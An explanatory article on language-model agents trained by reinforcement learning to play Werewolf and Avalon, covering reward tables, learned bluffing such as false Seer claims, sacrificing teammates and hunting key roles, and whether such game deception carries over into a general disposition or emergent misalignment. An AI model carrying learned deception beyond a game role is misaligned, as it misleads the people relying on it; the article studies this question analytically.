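# Betrayal and targeted elimination learned by reinforcement-trained agents in Werewolf and Avalon

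## The games, the training methods and the question

Werewolf and Avalon are social deduction games, party games in which players hold secret roles and try to work out, or hide, who is on which side. A few players know one another and try to defeat a larger group, most of whom don't know anyone else's role. This hidden minority wins by lying and sabotage, and in Werewolf also by killing its opponents one at a time. Dimitry Davidoff created Werewolf in 1986 as Mafia, and people still play it under both names. Avalon is the best-known variant of a board game called The Resistance.

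Since 2023, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, to play these games. The models play many games, and the training strengthens whatever behavior tended to come before a win. Some of the resulting agents frame innocent players and pick out the most dangerous opponents for removal. This behavior is hard to interpret as evidence about whether AI systems can learn treachery, because the rules of the games call for it. The questions are how much of the behavior the training added and whether any of it persists outside the role that called for it.

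### Werewolf with seven players

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a seven-player version of the game for language-model agents. Two players are Werewolves, and the village consists of a Seer, a Doctor and three plain Villagers. The Werewolves learn each other's identity at the start, and everyone else knows only their own role.

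Play begins at night. One Werewolf proposes a victim, and the other sees the proposal and makes the final choice; they may not kill each other. The Seer picks a player and learns whether that player is a Werewolf. The Doctor picks a player to protect, possibly themselves, without knowing whom the Werewolves have chosen. If the Doctor protects the chosen victim, nobody dies. In the morning everyone learns who died, if anyone did. The survivors then speak once each, in order. They can claim any role, and they can share, withhold or invent what they found out at night. Everyone then votes at the same time, for one player or for nobody. The player with the most votes leaves the game, and ties are broken at random. The votes are public, but the role of the player who leaves is not revealed, so the remaining players can go on believing a lie about that player.

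The village wins once both Werewolves are gone. The Werewolves win as soon as they equal the others in number, which can happen as early as the second night. If the first night's kill succeeds and the village then votes out an innocent player, two Werewolves and three others remain, and one more kill makes it two against two. A village that voted at random, with no help from the Seer or the Doctor, would have to vote out one Werewolf on the first day (two chances in six) and the other on the second (one chance in four), so it would win one game in twelve.

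### Avalon with five players

Nobody dies during play in Avalon. *AVALONBENCH* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes four basic roles. In a five-player game, Merlin and two Servants are good, and a Minion and the Assassin are evil. Merlin and the evil players know who is evil, while the Servants know nothing about the other players.

In the version of the game described in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), the players attempt up to five missions, with teams of two, three, two, three and three members. For each mission, a leader proposes a team and all five players vote on it in public. If a strict majority approves, the team goes; if not, the next player becomes leader and proposes another. After four rejections in a row, the fifth proposal goes ahead without a vote. In the version used in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues,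 2019), the fifth proposal is also put to a vote, and the evil side wins if it is rejected.

The members of an approved team then vote in secret for the mission to pass or fail, and a single fail vote makes it fail. Everyone learns how many fail votes there were, but not who cast them. Evil wins if three missions fail. If three succeed, the Assassin gets one guess at which player is Merlin. Evil wins if the guess is correct, and good wins otherwise.

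### Why the minority has to deceive, and whom it hunts

The evil players in Avalon cannot play openly, because no team has more than three members and the three good players are a majority of the voters. If the good players knew one another, they could staff and approve every mission themselves. An evil player can therefore sabotage a mission only after some good player has mistaken them for an ally. Werewolf is similar, because if the five villagers knew who the two Werewolves were, they could remove them in two votes.

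Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make a more general point in *Hidden-Role Games*. Any message that a good player could not have sent exposes its sender, so the hidden side has to keep to messages that a good player might plausibly send. In one of their examples, three players are each dealt a card, two marked good and one marked evil, and after talking they elect a winner by majority vote. The evil player claims to be good like everybody else, so the talk reveals nothing about who is evil, and the good side wins at most two times in three. In a second version, the two good cards are distinguishable, say one red and one blue, and everyone announces a colour. The evil player can only copy one of the good players or fail to name a colour, so whoever names a colour that no one else names is certainly good. The good players can elect that person, and their side wins every time.

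Mathematical analysis of Mafia leads to the same advice. In *Mafia*, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) analysed the game without special roles and found that the citizens can do no better than choose whom to vote out by a joint lottery. The mafia's best reply is to pose as citizens and vote with them, even when the lottery picks a member of the mafia.

A single well-informed player upsets this balance. In the analysis by Braverman and colleagues, a mafia facing no detective has a fair chance when its size is on the order of the square root of the population, or roughly a hundred members in a town of ten thousand. With one detective in the town, the mafia needs to be a fixed fraction of the population. The Seer is the detective of seven-player Werewolf, and each night the Seer survives, they learn one certain fact that they could share with the village. The Doctor's value is easier to measure,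 because a save on the first night lets the village survive a wrong vote on the first day that would otherwise leave it one kill from defeat.

Carminati and colleagues computed optimal play for five-player Avalon, assuming players can exchange private messages. The good side won 30 percent of games without special roles and two thirds of games with Merlin, which is exactly the chance that an Assassin guessing at random among the three good players will miss Merlin. Merlin therefore has to steer the Servants without seeming to know anything. Servants also deceive, although they are on the good side, and often pretend to have secret knowledge to draw the Assassin's attention.

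Targeted elimination means removing a player because their role poses a threat, and it is possible only if others can learn that role. *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026) proves that in a game with one Mafioso and one Detective, the village can use cryptography to let the Detective direct the voting anonymously. The Mafioso can then do no better than act like a Villager by day and kill at random by night. If the Mafioso poses as the Detective in a game with five or more players, the village votes out both claimants in turn and is certain to win.

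People around a table have no such protocol, and neither do language models that talk in plain sentences. A Seer who has found a Werewolf must say so aloud, and from then on the Werewolves know whom to kill. Open talk also lets a Werewolf falsely claim to be the Seer, usually with an invented result against an innocent player. The village must then decide which of the two players to believe. Brand's proof concerns a lone Mafioso, who loses the game if exposed. A pair of Werewolves can lose one member and still win, so the same bluff may be worth the risk to them.

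### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward, without a stock of correct answers to copy. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the history of the game so far, and takes an action: a kill, a vote, a statement. The rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation is the policy, and in practice it is nearly always a neural network. At some steps the agent also receives a number, the reward. Brandizzi, Grossi and Iocchi (2021), in *RLupus*, who applied the method to Werewolf, write the total that the agent should maximise as a discounted sum:

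R_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.95, a win worth 100 points five steps from now counts for about 77 today. In the most common family of methods, the training program runs a batch of games, then adjusts the network to make actions more probable if they led to better results than expected and less probable if they led to worse ones. Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm that Brandizzi and colleagues used, also limits how much each adjustment can change the policy. Agents can learn to lie this way without being told to, because if Werewolves who accuse innocent players win more often, training makes such accusations more frequent.

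How to interpret a learned behavior depends on what was rewarded. An outcome reward depends only on winning or losing. A shaping reward is added for an intermediate event, which speeds up learning because the agent gets a signal before the game ends. Xu and colleagues used both. They gave each winner 100 points and each loser minus 100, with smaller amounts along the way, such as 5 points to the Werewolves for a successful night kill. An agent that comes to hunt the Seer after training on outcomes alone has learned that doing so wins games, but if the designers rewarded the Seer's death, the hunting largely reflects what they specified.

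An agent also needs opponents. In self-play, it trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. This takes few resources, but the agent can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each new strategy beats the last one and loses to an older one. Population-based training addresses this by giving the agent a varied pool of teammates and opponents, which also makes it less dependent on the quirks of one partner.

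Since the same agent may be a Werewolf in one game and the Doctor in the next, its policy usually takes the role as an input. The notation for such a role-conditioned policy is

π(action | observation, role)

where π (pi) is the policy and the vertical bar means "given". The whole expression is the probability of an action, given what the player has observed and which role the player holds; for any one observation and role, the probabilities of all the possible actions add up to 1. To take invented numbers, an agent might have π(claim to be the Seer | first morning, Werewolf) = 0.4 and π(claim to be the Seer | first morning, Villager) = 0.01. The morning and the network are the same, and only the role differs. In the system of Xu and colleagues the role reaches the policy network as part of a list of numbers, while a language model that plays directly can read it in its prompt, the text that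 sets the task. Training can drive the two probabilities far apart, because a bluff that earns reward for a Werewolf will usually cost a Villager the game. But both come out of one set of network weights, and nothing in the method guarantees that a change made for the Werewolf leaves everything else alone.

Researchers were training Werewolf agents with reinforcement learning before the agents could hold a conversation. Many early programs exchanged messages in a predefined protocol, as *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (2023) recounts, and Wang and Kaneko's 2018 work dates from that period. A workshop paper from the same year, *Application of Deep Q Network in Werewolf Game Agents* (2018), divides the game into two problems, whom to trust or kill and what information to exchange. It addresses only the first, with a network that learned from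 500,000 games to estimate the value of each choice. *Werewolf Game Agent Using Q-learning and Estimation of Role* describes an agent that trained only as a Werewolf, because contest entrants did poorly in that role. In RLupus, by Brandizzi and colleagues, the villagers learned while the Werewolves followed fixed scripts. In nine-player games, the villagers' share of wins rose from 4.4 percent without communication to as much as 45 percent once they could send signals with no preset meaning. The researchers considered letting the Werewolves learn too, but decided against it because it would have made it harder to study how a language emerges. Agents did not learn to deceive in words until researchers used language models.

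### Three things called betrayal

Betrayal, in the sense that matters for these games, is harming someone who relies on you. The word covers three rather different acts.

The most common form of betrayal is deceiving a trusting opponent. A Werewolf persuades a Villager to vote with it, or an evil player in Avalon talks its way onto a team. The victim relies on the deceiver by mistake, but all the players know that such mistakes will happen. Carminati and colleagues nonetheless count AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, among the settings that hidden-role games can model. In that setting, the hidden defector is a misaligned system that deceives its user into trusting its suggestions.

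Sacrificing a teammate means accusing or voting against a member of one's own hidden side in order to look innocent. Werewolves in the seven-player game cannot kill each other at night, so a sacrifice has to happen by day. It is arguably the mildest betrayal in the game, though it looks like the worst, because the whole team shares the result; it would be more serious if partners had separate stakes. Under the winning reward of Xu and colleagues, a Werewolf voted out by its partner still receives 100 points if the partner wins.

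Changing sides means turning on a team whose goal one had shared. Standard Werewolf and Avalon rule this out because players keep the side they are dealt for the whole game. Even the "possessed", a role in the five-player Werewolf of *Development of Real-World Agent System for Werewolf Game* (Wang, Osawa and colleagues, 2018), doesn't change sides. The possessed appears as a villager when the seer checks, but is a spy from the start and wins with the werewolf. An agent can learn about changing sides only in variants such as One Night Werewolf, where a player's card can change during the night. Results on lying to opponents are weak evidence about changing sides.

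### Disposition or role-play

A disposition is a tendency that persists when the role, instruction and reward that produced it are all absent. Role-play is behaviour that depends on a prompt assigning a character or role, and stops when the assignment ends. An agent that lies in most of its games as a Werewolf fits both descriptions equally well. A higher win rate after training does not distinguish between them, because better role-play would also raise it.

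Telling them apart requires giving the trained agent an ordinary task with no secret role, no request to deceive and nothing to gain from deceiving, and counting how often it misleads the people or programs that depend on it. The same model from before the training needs the same test, because language models also say false things without training on these games. In the notation above, the test compares π(deceive | o) before and after training, where o is an observation from outside the game. If the two are equal, the training only made the agent better at playing a role. If the trained agent deceives more, the deception has carried over outside the game. The most serious result would be emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad conduct leads to a broad range of it.

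Intermediate results would be harder to interpret. An agent might bluff more in other competitive games and in negotiations, yet stay honest when helping someone with a spreadsheet. A test that includes suspects, votes or secrets, and so resembles another round of Werewolf, can also accidentally prompt the agent to resume its game role.

The easiest test is to watch the same agent play as a Villager, but training also rewarded it for helping the village in that role. Honest play there shows that the policy responds to its role, but not how the agent would behave in situations where training rewarded neither honesty nor deception. Those situations would need separate tests.

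## A trained policy that chooses among GPT-3.5's moves in seven-player Werewolf

The agent that Xu and colleagues built for seven-player Werewolf combines GPT-3.5, the OpenAI language model behind the first version of ChatGPT, with a much smaller neural network. GPT-3.5 analyzes the game, proposes possible moves and writes everything the agent says. The small network then picks one of the moves. Reinforcement learning trains only the small network, over 10 million steps of play, and leaves GPT-3.5's weights unchanged. Anything the agent learned about lying or killing is therefore in how the small network chooses among moves that GPT-3.5 could already propose.

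The researchers divided the work this way because language models can choose badly even when they reason well. They had GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, play rock-paper-scissors 100 times and work out the best strategy before each game. It correctly concluded every time that it should pick at random with equal chances, but it clearly favoured Rock, so an opponent could beat it overall by always playing Paper. Xu and colleagues call this an intrinsic bias and attribute it to the model's training text. Retraining the language model might have removed the bias, but they judged that this would take too much data and computation. Training a small network to correct only the final choice takes much less of both.

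### How the agent arrives at a move

Before each move, GPT-3.5 sorts the record of the game into facts, potential truths, and potential deceptions. The facts are votes, announcements, and the agent's own role and night actions. A statement made in discussion counts as a potential truth if the model has rated the speaker's reliability above 6 on a scale from 1 to 10, and as a potential deception otherwise. The model then reassesses every other player, giving a likely role, a reliability rating, its reasoning, and the supporting items from the record. A statement that it never cites as support drops out of the record.

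An agent playing a Werewolf knows from the start who is on its side, so this step mainly gives it a guess at which opponent is the Seer and which is the Doctor. Targeted elimination depends on that guess, which GPT-3.5 makes without additional training.

GPT-3.5 next proposes three moves. For night actions and votes, the program asks in a single request for several moves that correspond to different strategies. For statements, it asks for one, adds it to the prompt, and asks for another that differs strategically, until there are three. GPT-3.5 also writes private reasoning for each candidate, so when the researchers quote an agent's thoughts, the wording comes entirely from GPT-3.5 rather than the trained network.

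The small network cannot read, so an OpenAI embedding model turns the game record and each candidate into a long list of numbers that roughly captures the meaning of the text. Another list represents the agent itself, including its player number and role. A layer of self-attention, a component that language models also use, adjusts each list in light of the others. To score a candidate, the network multiplies its numbers with those for the game record, position by position, and scales the sum. In the standard form of this calculation, the scores s₁, s₂ and s₃ turn into probabilities as follows:

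π(candidate 1 | observation, role) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would give the three candidates probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. Training works by changing the scores.

This design limits what training can add, because the policy can only choose among moves GPT-3.5 proposes. As a hypothetical example, suppose GPT-3.5 includes one false Seer claim among its three candidates in 30 of 100 comparable situations. A network that chose at random would make the claim in about 10 of them. Training could raise that number to 30 or lower it to zero, but it could not produce the claim in the other 70 situations, even if a bluff would have worked well there.

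### The pool of other players

Xu and colleagues trained the network with multi-agent Proximal Policy Optimization (MAPPO). MAPPO extends Proximal Policy Optimization, which Brandizzi and colleagues used, to games with several learning players. It usually includes a second network that estimates how well each position should turn out and is needed only during training.

The pool of other players contained the network itself, its earlier versions, and GPT-3.5 agents that made the deductions described above and then produced a single move in a prescribed style. On the village side, one kind of agent hid its role to gather information, another revealed its role as soon as it learned something important, and a third had no special instruction. Of the three kinds of Werewolf, the quiet follower went along with the others' opinions, the active contributor posed as a Villager hunting for Werewolves,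 and the "aggressive accuser" was prompted to accuse others "to create chaos and divert suspicion from yourself".

During training, the agent played with others whose prompts told them to frame players, though its own prompts prescribed no such style. As a Villager it could learn to discount wild accusations, and as a Werewolf it could learn which of its candidate moves worked well with a partner who accused everybody. Because the researchers had written aggression into the other players' prompts, it is harder to describe the agent's own aggressive play as spontaneous.

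The evidence that the mixed pool made much difference is weaker. An agent trained by self-play alone won 66 percent of its games as the Werewolves and 26 percent as the village, compared with 70 and 30 percent for the agent trained with the pool. The error margins are 2 to 4 points.

### Instructions and rewards

The night prompt orders a Werewolf to choose one player to kill from a list of permitted victims, with no option of sparing everyone. One therefore couldn't tell how aggressive the agent had become by counting its kills, only by looking at which victims it chose. The voting prompt does allow a player not to vote. It instructs Villagers to vote for the player most likely to be a Werewolf and Werewolves to vote "to maximize the Werewolves' benefit", so the partisan aim was in the instructions before any training began.

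The rewards then trained the network to favor some moves over others. Every Werewolf receives the points in the middle column, no matter which one caused the event.

| Event | Each Werewolf | Other players |
|---|---|---|
| The Werewolves win | +100 | −100 |
| The village wins | −100 | +100 |
| A night kill succeeds | +5 | −5 |
| The Doctor saves the victim | −5 | +5 to the Doctor |
| The Seer finds a Werewolf | −2 | +2 to the Seer |
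| A player on the village side votes for a Werewolf | −1 | +1 to that voter |
| A player on the village side votes for an innocent player | +1 | −1 to that voter |
| The vote removes a Werewolf | −5 | +5 |
| The vote removes an innocent player | +5 | −5 |

The latest version of the paper gives both sides −5 when a Werewolf is removed, which would punish the villagers for succeeding. This is apparently a misprint, because an earlier version gives the villagers +5.

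Each Werewolf gets 10 points more for a successful kill than for an attempt that the Doctor blocks, whoever the victim is. Killing the Seer carries only a small extra incentive, because it saves the pair 2 points for each Werewolf the Seer would have gone on to find. The main reason to hunt the Seer is that it helps to win the game, so an agent that learned to do it would have learned it largely from the results of games.

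Werewolves were rewarded immediately for misleading voters. If three Villagers voted for an innocent player and that player was eliminated, each Werewolf gained 3 points for the votes and 5 for the elimination. If the same three Villagers voted out a Werewolf, each Werewolf lost 8 points. The 16-point difference was worth as much as a rise of 8 percentage points in the chance of winning, before discounting. The designers thus built in a reward for successful framing, even though they never mentioned lying. Villagers had the opposite incentive, since each earned a point for a correct vote and lost one for a mistaken vote.

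Players get no reward for what they say. A false Seer claim earns points only if it shifts votes, protects the speaker or helps to win the game. A Werewolf also gets no reward for its own vote, but if the vote removes its partner, both Werewolves lose 5 points. The reward therefore discourages sacrificing a teammate in the short run, and the agent could learn to do it only because of later benefits.

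### What training changed

Xu and colleagues compared the trained agent with plain GPT-3.5 in three situations. Plain GPT-3.5 made the same deductions but produced a single move, without a list of candidates or a trained network to choose among them.

On the first night, the plain agent had a marked preference for killing Player 0, while the trained agent spread its kills almost evenly over the possible victims. An even spread is the opposite of targeted elimination, but it is the safest approach because a Doctor who noticed a pattern could protect the favourite victim. The roles are random and nobody has spoken yet, so the Werewolves cannot tell the Seer from a Villager. The clearest measured change in how the agent kills is the loss of its arbitrary preference for one player.

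In the other two situations, the agent plays for the village. As the Doctor, the plain agent protected itself on the first night 62 percent of the time, and the trained agent did so 94 percent of the time. Protecting itself is the better choice because any other player might be a Werewolf. When two players both claimed to be the Seer, plain GPT-3.5 as a Villager declined to vote with a probability of 0.69. The trained Villager abstained much less and more often voted out the impostor. Training therefore improved the village's response to false Seer claims, although it could also reward a Werewolf for making them.

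It is hard to tell from these comparisons how much of the change is due to reinforcement learning, because the trained agent also had three candidates to choose from. Even a random choice among three different victims would reduce a preference for Player 0, and the researchers note that random sampling already makes play unpredictable. Their main test of the network's contribution was to have GPT-3.5 choose among the candidates instead. A further comparison with a random choice would have been useful.

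That test removed the agent's components one after another and set each reduced version against the full agent. The table gives the percentage of games won, with the reported error margin in brackets.

| Version of the agent | As the village | As the Werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 30 (3) | 70 (3) |
| GPT-3.5 chooses among the candidates | 23 (3) | 61 (4) |
| GPT-3.5 proposes a single move | 22 (4) | 61 (5) |
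| GPT-3.5 also makes no deductions | 16 (2) | 54 (4) |

Replacing the language model's choice with the trained network's added 9 points for the Werewolves and 7 for the village, though the village gained more relative to its starting point. If the margins are standard errors, each difference is somewhat less than two combined standard errors, so the improvement is likely but its size is uncertain. The list of candidates made almost no difference without a trained network to choose from it. A GPT-3.5 agent with none of these additions already won 54 percent of its games as the Werewolves against a trained village.

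Xu and colleagues also measured the network's contribution separately for night actions, statements and votes. The differences are close to the error margins, so it remains unclear whether the trained Werewolves won more often because they lied, killed or voted better. Only better lying would be evidence of learned deception.

In the tournament, five agents met in every pairing for 100 games, with one agent playing all five villagers and the other playing both Werewolves. Of the full agent's four rivals, ReAct prompts the model to reason and act, ReCon plans a move and then reconsiders it from the other players' point of view, and Concurrent retrieves information from the game and reflects on past experience. Atomic also learned by reinforcement, but its network picks from 13 ready-made moves, such as claiming to be the Seer, and the language model then puts the move into words. The full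 agent had the best results in both roles against every opponent. Xu and colleagues attribute its lead over Atomic to the fixed list, which cannot cover everything a player might want to say. Atomic's designers also included the false Seer claim in that list, whereas the full agent relied on GPT-3.5 to suggest it.

An earlier version of the paper also reports results for games without communication. The trained village's win rate fell from 30 percent to 6 percent, and villages made up of the other agents tested won 4 or 5 percent. These rates are slightly below the one game in twelve that a village voting at random would win, as one might expect when the two Werewolves know not to vote for each other. The Werewolves would do best if nobody spoke, because open discussion helps the village more than it helps them, and their lies recover only part of that loss.

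### Playing with people

The researchers recruited 160 people, who each played ten games in a row. The participants knew which players were AI agents, and the consent form warned them that the agents might make dishonest statements. In each game, a single person or agent joined either six copies of the trained agent or six people.

In games with six people, the trained agent won 67 percent of the time as a Werewolf, a human player won 66 percent, and plain GPT-3.5 won 54 percent. On the village side, the figures were 36, 38 and 29 percent. Each figure is an average over 100 games, so the chance error is about five points. The trained agent's 13-point lead over plain GPT-3.5 as a Werewolf is therefore suggestive, and it matched the human players only approximately. Even an approximate match is notable because the agent had never trained with people. A Werewolf also has a human partner, so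 the agent's deception accounts for only part of each win.

An earlier version of the paper reports how 80 participants' results changed over their ten games. When plain GPT-3.5 played the Werewolves, the win rate of people on the village side rose from about 32 percent in the first five games to 52 percent in the last five. Against the trained agent, it rose from about 22 to 32 percent. Xu and colleagues call the second result relatively even, although it does show some learning. The figures are rough because the groups were small, but they fit the explanation that training made the agent less predictable, which would make its lies harder to recognise even if it lied no more often.

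In one of the published games, a Werewolf deceived the agent, though the village still won. The agent was the Doctor, and the other six players were people. The real Seer announced that Player 0 was a Werewolf. The other Werewolf replied by claiming to be the Seer and declared the agent innocent. Werewolves know who is on their side, so the declaration was accurate, and it persuaded the agent. The agent urged everyone to vote out the real Seer, and the following night it protected the Werewolf who had lied to it. Another human player spotted the trick during the discussion and remarked that a Werewolf posing as the Seer could hand out "good credit" in this way.

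### The false Seer claim and the accused teammate

Xu and colleagues report four behaviours that they call emergent. Concealment and cooperation are the basic ones, and bluffing and sacrificing are more advanced. Concealment includes a Seer who keeps quiet because it has nothing useful to report, and a Werewolf who gives up the chance to vote against an opponent because everyone else is calling for caution.

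In the example of bluffing, the agent is a Werewolf and the last to speak before the vote. It notes in its private reasoning that nobody has claimed to be the Seer and that doing so would divert suspicion from itself. It then tells the village that it is the Seer and that it checked Player 4 during the night and found a Werewolf, although Player 4 is innocent. It adds that it hopes the Doctor will protect it and calls on everyone to vote Player 4 out.

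The timing is good because players speak only once a day. The real Seer, if still alive, can contradict the claim, but not until the next morning. Removing Player 4 would not expose the lie, because roles stay hidden. A Doctor who believes the claim will also protect a Werewolf that night, leaving everyone else exposed.

In the example of sacrificing, the Seer has accused the agent's partner, Player 6. The agent votes for Player 6. It reasons that losing its partner would be a disadvantage, but that suspicion is already high and voting with the others would help maintain its disguise.

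Both examples show treachery that fits the situation, but neither shows that training produced it, since language models with no training in the game also bluff in Werewolf. GPT-3.5 supplied the reasoning that identified the right moment, and the network only chose that candidate over two others. Measuring what training added would require counting how often the agent chose such moves with and without the trained network. An appendix to an earlier version describes its study of the behaviours as both quantitative and qualitative, but it contains no counts, only two examples of concealment and one each of cooperation, bluffing and sacrificing. The appendix to the latest version also has only examples.

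The complete games that Xu and colleagues print help correct the impression given by the selected examples. In one game, the Doctor reveals their role on the first day, the Seer then openly names a Werewolf, and the village votes that Werewolf out. That night the surviving Werewolf could attack either the Seer or the Doctor, but it kills an ordinary Villager. It may expect the Doctor to guard the Seer, but the Doctor has chosen self-protection again. The Seer checks that same Villager during the night and so misses the remaining Werewolf, which then helps vote out the Doctor, kills the Seer on the third night and wins.

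In the other game, the Werewolves go after the Seer more directly and fail. When the Seer claims the role on the first day, both Werewolves cast doubt on the claim and vote for the Seer, but the village votes out one of the Werewolves. The surviving Werewolf tries to kill the Seer that night, but this time the Doctor has protected the Seer. The Seer, who checked the survivor that same night, names it as a Werewolf in the morning, and all five other players vote it out. Neither game contains a false Seer claim, and in both the surviving Werewolf did not vote against its partner, even though its vote could not have saved the partner. Two games are too few to estimate frequencies, but they show that the agent did not always bluff, sacrifice its partner or go straight for the Seer.

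### When giving up a teammate pays

The reward table makes it possible to calculate when a Werewolf that maximises its reward should vote against its partner. Let Δp be the net change in the Werewolves' chance of winning that results from the vote, with the loss of the partner already counted in. Let c be the number of shaping points that the vote costs, and n the number of steps until the game ends. Since a win instead of a loss is worth 200 points, the vote pays if

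200 · γⁿ · Δp > c

Suppose the vote is decisive and nobody would otherwise have left the game, so c is 5. If the result followed at once, the sacrifice would break even at a net gain of 5/200, or 2.5 percentage points. If the result comes ten steps later and γ is 0.95, the 200 points are discounted to about 120, and the threshold rises to about 4.2 percentage points. If an innocent player would have left in the partner's place, the Werewolves also forgo the 5 points for that removal, so c is 10 and the thresholds double to 5 and about 8.4 percentage points.

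These gains look modest, but a decisive vote will rarely achieve them, because losing a partner is so damaging in a game this small. On the first day after a successful kill, two Werewolves face four other players. Ignoring the Doctor, the Werewolves win with their next kill if the village removes an innocent player. If it removes the partner instead, the survivor faces four players, kills one during the night and must then survive a vote among the remaining four. A village voting at random would catch it one time in four, so the sacrifice lowers the chance of winning from 100 to 75 percent. Even if nobody ever suspected the survivor, the chance would only return to 100 percent. The Doctor might save someone, which weakens this conclusion a little but does not make the sacrifice a generally good idea.

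If the partner is going to be voted out anyway, the 5 points are lost whatever the agent does, so c is zero. The vote then affects only how the village sees the survivor, and almost any gain is enough to justify voting against the partner. The published example is close to this situation, since the Seer had accused Player 6 and suspicion was high. The rewards thus favour sacrificing a teammate mainly when the teammate cannot be saved. Such a vote takes little from the partner and may even help them, because they share in any win.

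The players vote at the same time, however, so a Werewolf can only estimate whether its partner will be eliminated anyway. If there is a 20 percent chance that its vote will tip the result from an innocent player to the partner, the expected loss in shaping reward is 2 points, and the likely reduction in its chance of winning matters far more. A well-trained network should therefore vote against its partner only when the partner is nearly certain to be eliminated. Xu and colleagues say this is when the agent uses the tactic, but they do not report how reliably it recognises such situations.

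### Slips in the deception, and how far the training reaches

Training could also have made the agent a better deceiver by reducing its mistakes. For each statement, GPT-3.5 first reasons as a Werewolf and then has to speak as an innocent player. It sometimes confuses the two and reveals its role in public. It also contradicts itself, as when one Werewolf claimed to be the Doctor on the first day, then said on the second that it had no information from the night, which a real Doctor would have had. Xu and colleagues write that generating several candidates and having a trained network choose among them makes the agent reveal its role much less often and also reduces contradictions, but they give no figures for either.

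If they are right, some of the increase in wins came from filtering out blunders, which can improve an agent's play without making it lie more often or invent new lies. The difference may not matter much to the players being deceived, since a liar who no longer confesses by accident is more dangerous, but it does affect what we can conclude about what the agent learned. Avoiding statements such as "I am a Werewolf" is a basic requirement of the role, and a network could learn to do this from the rewards without acquiring a general tendency to deceive.

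The trained network carries over to slightly different games. Without retraining, it raised the reported win rate from 18 to 23 percent in a six-player game and from 27 to 30 percent in an eight-player game. Xu and colleagues expect that larger changes, such as new conditions for winning, would require retraining. They believe the general method would also work in Avalon with new prompts and a new pool of players.

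The network has little to act on outside such games, because it does not write text or set goals, and it needs a game record, a role and a list of candidate moves. Training it left GPT-3.5's weights unchanged, so for the language model on its own, π(deceive | o) is the same before and after training, whatever task o comes from. Training therefore could not have given GPT-3.5 a lasting disposition to betray or caused emergent misalignment in it. This follows from the design and is not evidence that a language model would stay unaffected if training changed its own weights. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) presents a later method from the same group that does change the language model's weights.

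## Werewolf strategies computed first and then trained into Llama

*Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* uses the same seven-player game but drops the separate network that picked from GPT-3.5's suggestions. Its method, Latent Space Policy Optimization (LSPO), computes which kinds of speech win games and then retrains a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to produce them more often. The process then repeats with the retrained model. The earlier agent could bluff only when GPT-3.5 generated a bluff, but LSPO changes what the language model generates, so any treacherous strategy it finds is trained into the model's weights.

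### Sorting speeches into types

Kills and votes are choices from a short list of names, but the number of possible speeches is practically unlimited. To reduce the speeches to a manageable list, the researchers have Llama play 1,000 games against itself. Each time a player has to speak, Llama writes three strategically different candidates, and the program uses one at random. An embedding model turns every speech into 1,536 numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts each role's speeches into k groups. It assigns each speech to the nearest of k centre points, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.

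The researchers set k, the number of types of speech, themselves. In the first iteration the Werewolf has three types and every other role has two, and each later iteration adds one type per role. In the simplified game, players choose a type of speech instead of a sentence, and the other rules stay the same. With so few types, the simplified game probably cannot distinguish a false accusation against the Doctor from one against a plain Villager. If so, the strategy computed from it can include making a false accusation, but Llama chooses whom to accuse.

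### Solving the simplified game

The researchers solve this game with counterfactual regret minimization, which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced and tested on poker. The computer plays against itself over and over. For each action in each situation, it keeps a running total of how much better the player would have done by taking that action there. This total is the action's regret, and LSPO updates it after each round t:

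R_t(a) = R_(t−1)(a) + u(σ_t with a) − u(σ_t)

Here σ_t (sigma) is all the players' current strategies, and u(σ_t) is the reward the player can expect from them. The term u(σ_t with a) is the expected reward if the player takes action a in this situation and nothing else changes. The full method also weights each difference by the chance that the situation would arise if the player were trying to reach it, which is why it is called "counterfactual". In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret. If no action has positive regret, it picks at random.

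This example ignores the weighting and uses the invented rewards below for a Werewolf's three types of speech. In round 1, the Werewolf chooses each type a third of the time, so its expected reward is −50.

| | Pose as a Villager | False Seer claim | Accidental confession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward in round 1 | 60 | 90 | −300 |
| Regret after round 1 | 110 | 140 | −250 |
| Probability in round 2 | 44% | 56% | 0% |
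| Expected reward in round 2 | 60 | 30 | −300 |
| Regret after round 2 | 126.8 | 126.8 | −593.2 |
| Probability in round 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

By round 2 the villagers have learned to be more suspicious of Seer claims, so a false one earns the Werewolf only 30. Its average payoff is now 43.2, so the regret for the false claim falls by 13.2 and the regret for posing as a Villager rises by 16.8. In round 3 the Werewolf makes the false claim a little less often, and it has not confessed since round 1.

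Zinkevich and colleagues prove that in a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The proof doesn't cover seven-player Werewolf, so when the LSPO researchers call their strategies near-optimal, they are relying on the method working well in practice. Because the game is also too large to search completely, a neural network estimates the regrets, and the program looks only a few moves ahead before playing out the rest of the game with its existing strategies.

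Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2018) introduced the neural-network version in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* to avoid simplifying games by hand. They warn that a simplified game may lose important strategic nuances, and that designing a good one requires already knowing the solution. DeepRole, the Avalon program of Serrino and colleagues, did not have to handle speech because its players did not talk. LSPO has to simplify the game, and it repeats the process to improve a poor first simplification.

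### What the rewards favour

Players gain 300 points for a win and lose 300 for a loss. Every survivor gets 5 points per round. A player whom the village votes out loses 10 points, their teammates lose 5 and their opponents gain 5. Players on the village side also gain 20 points for a correct vote and lose 20 for an incorrect one.

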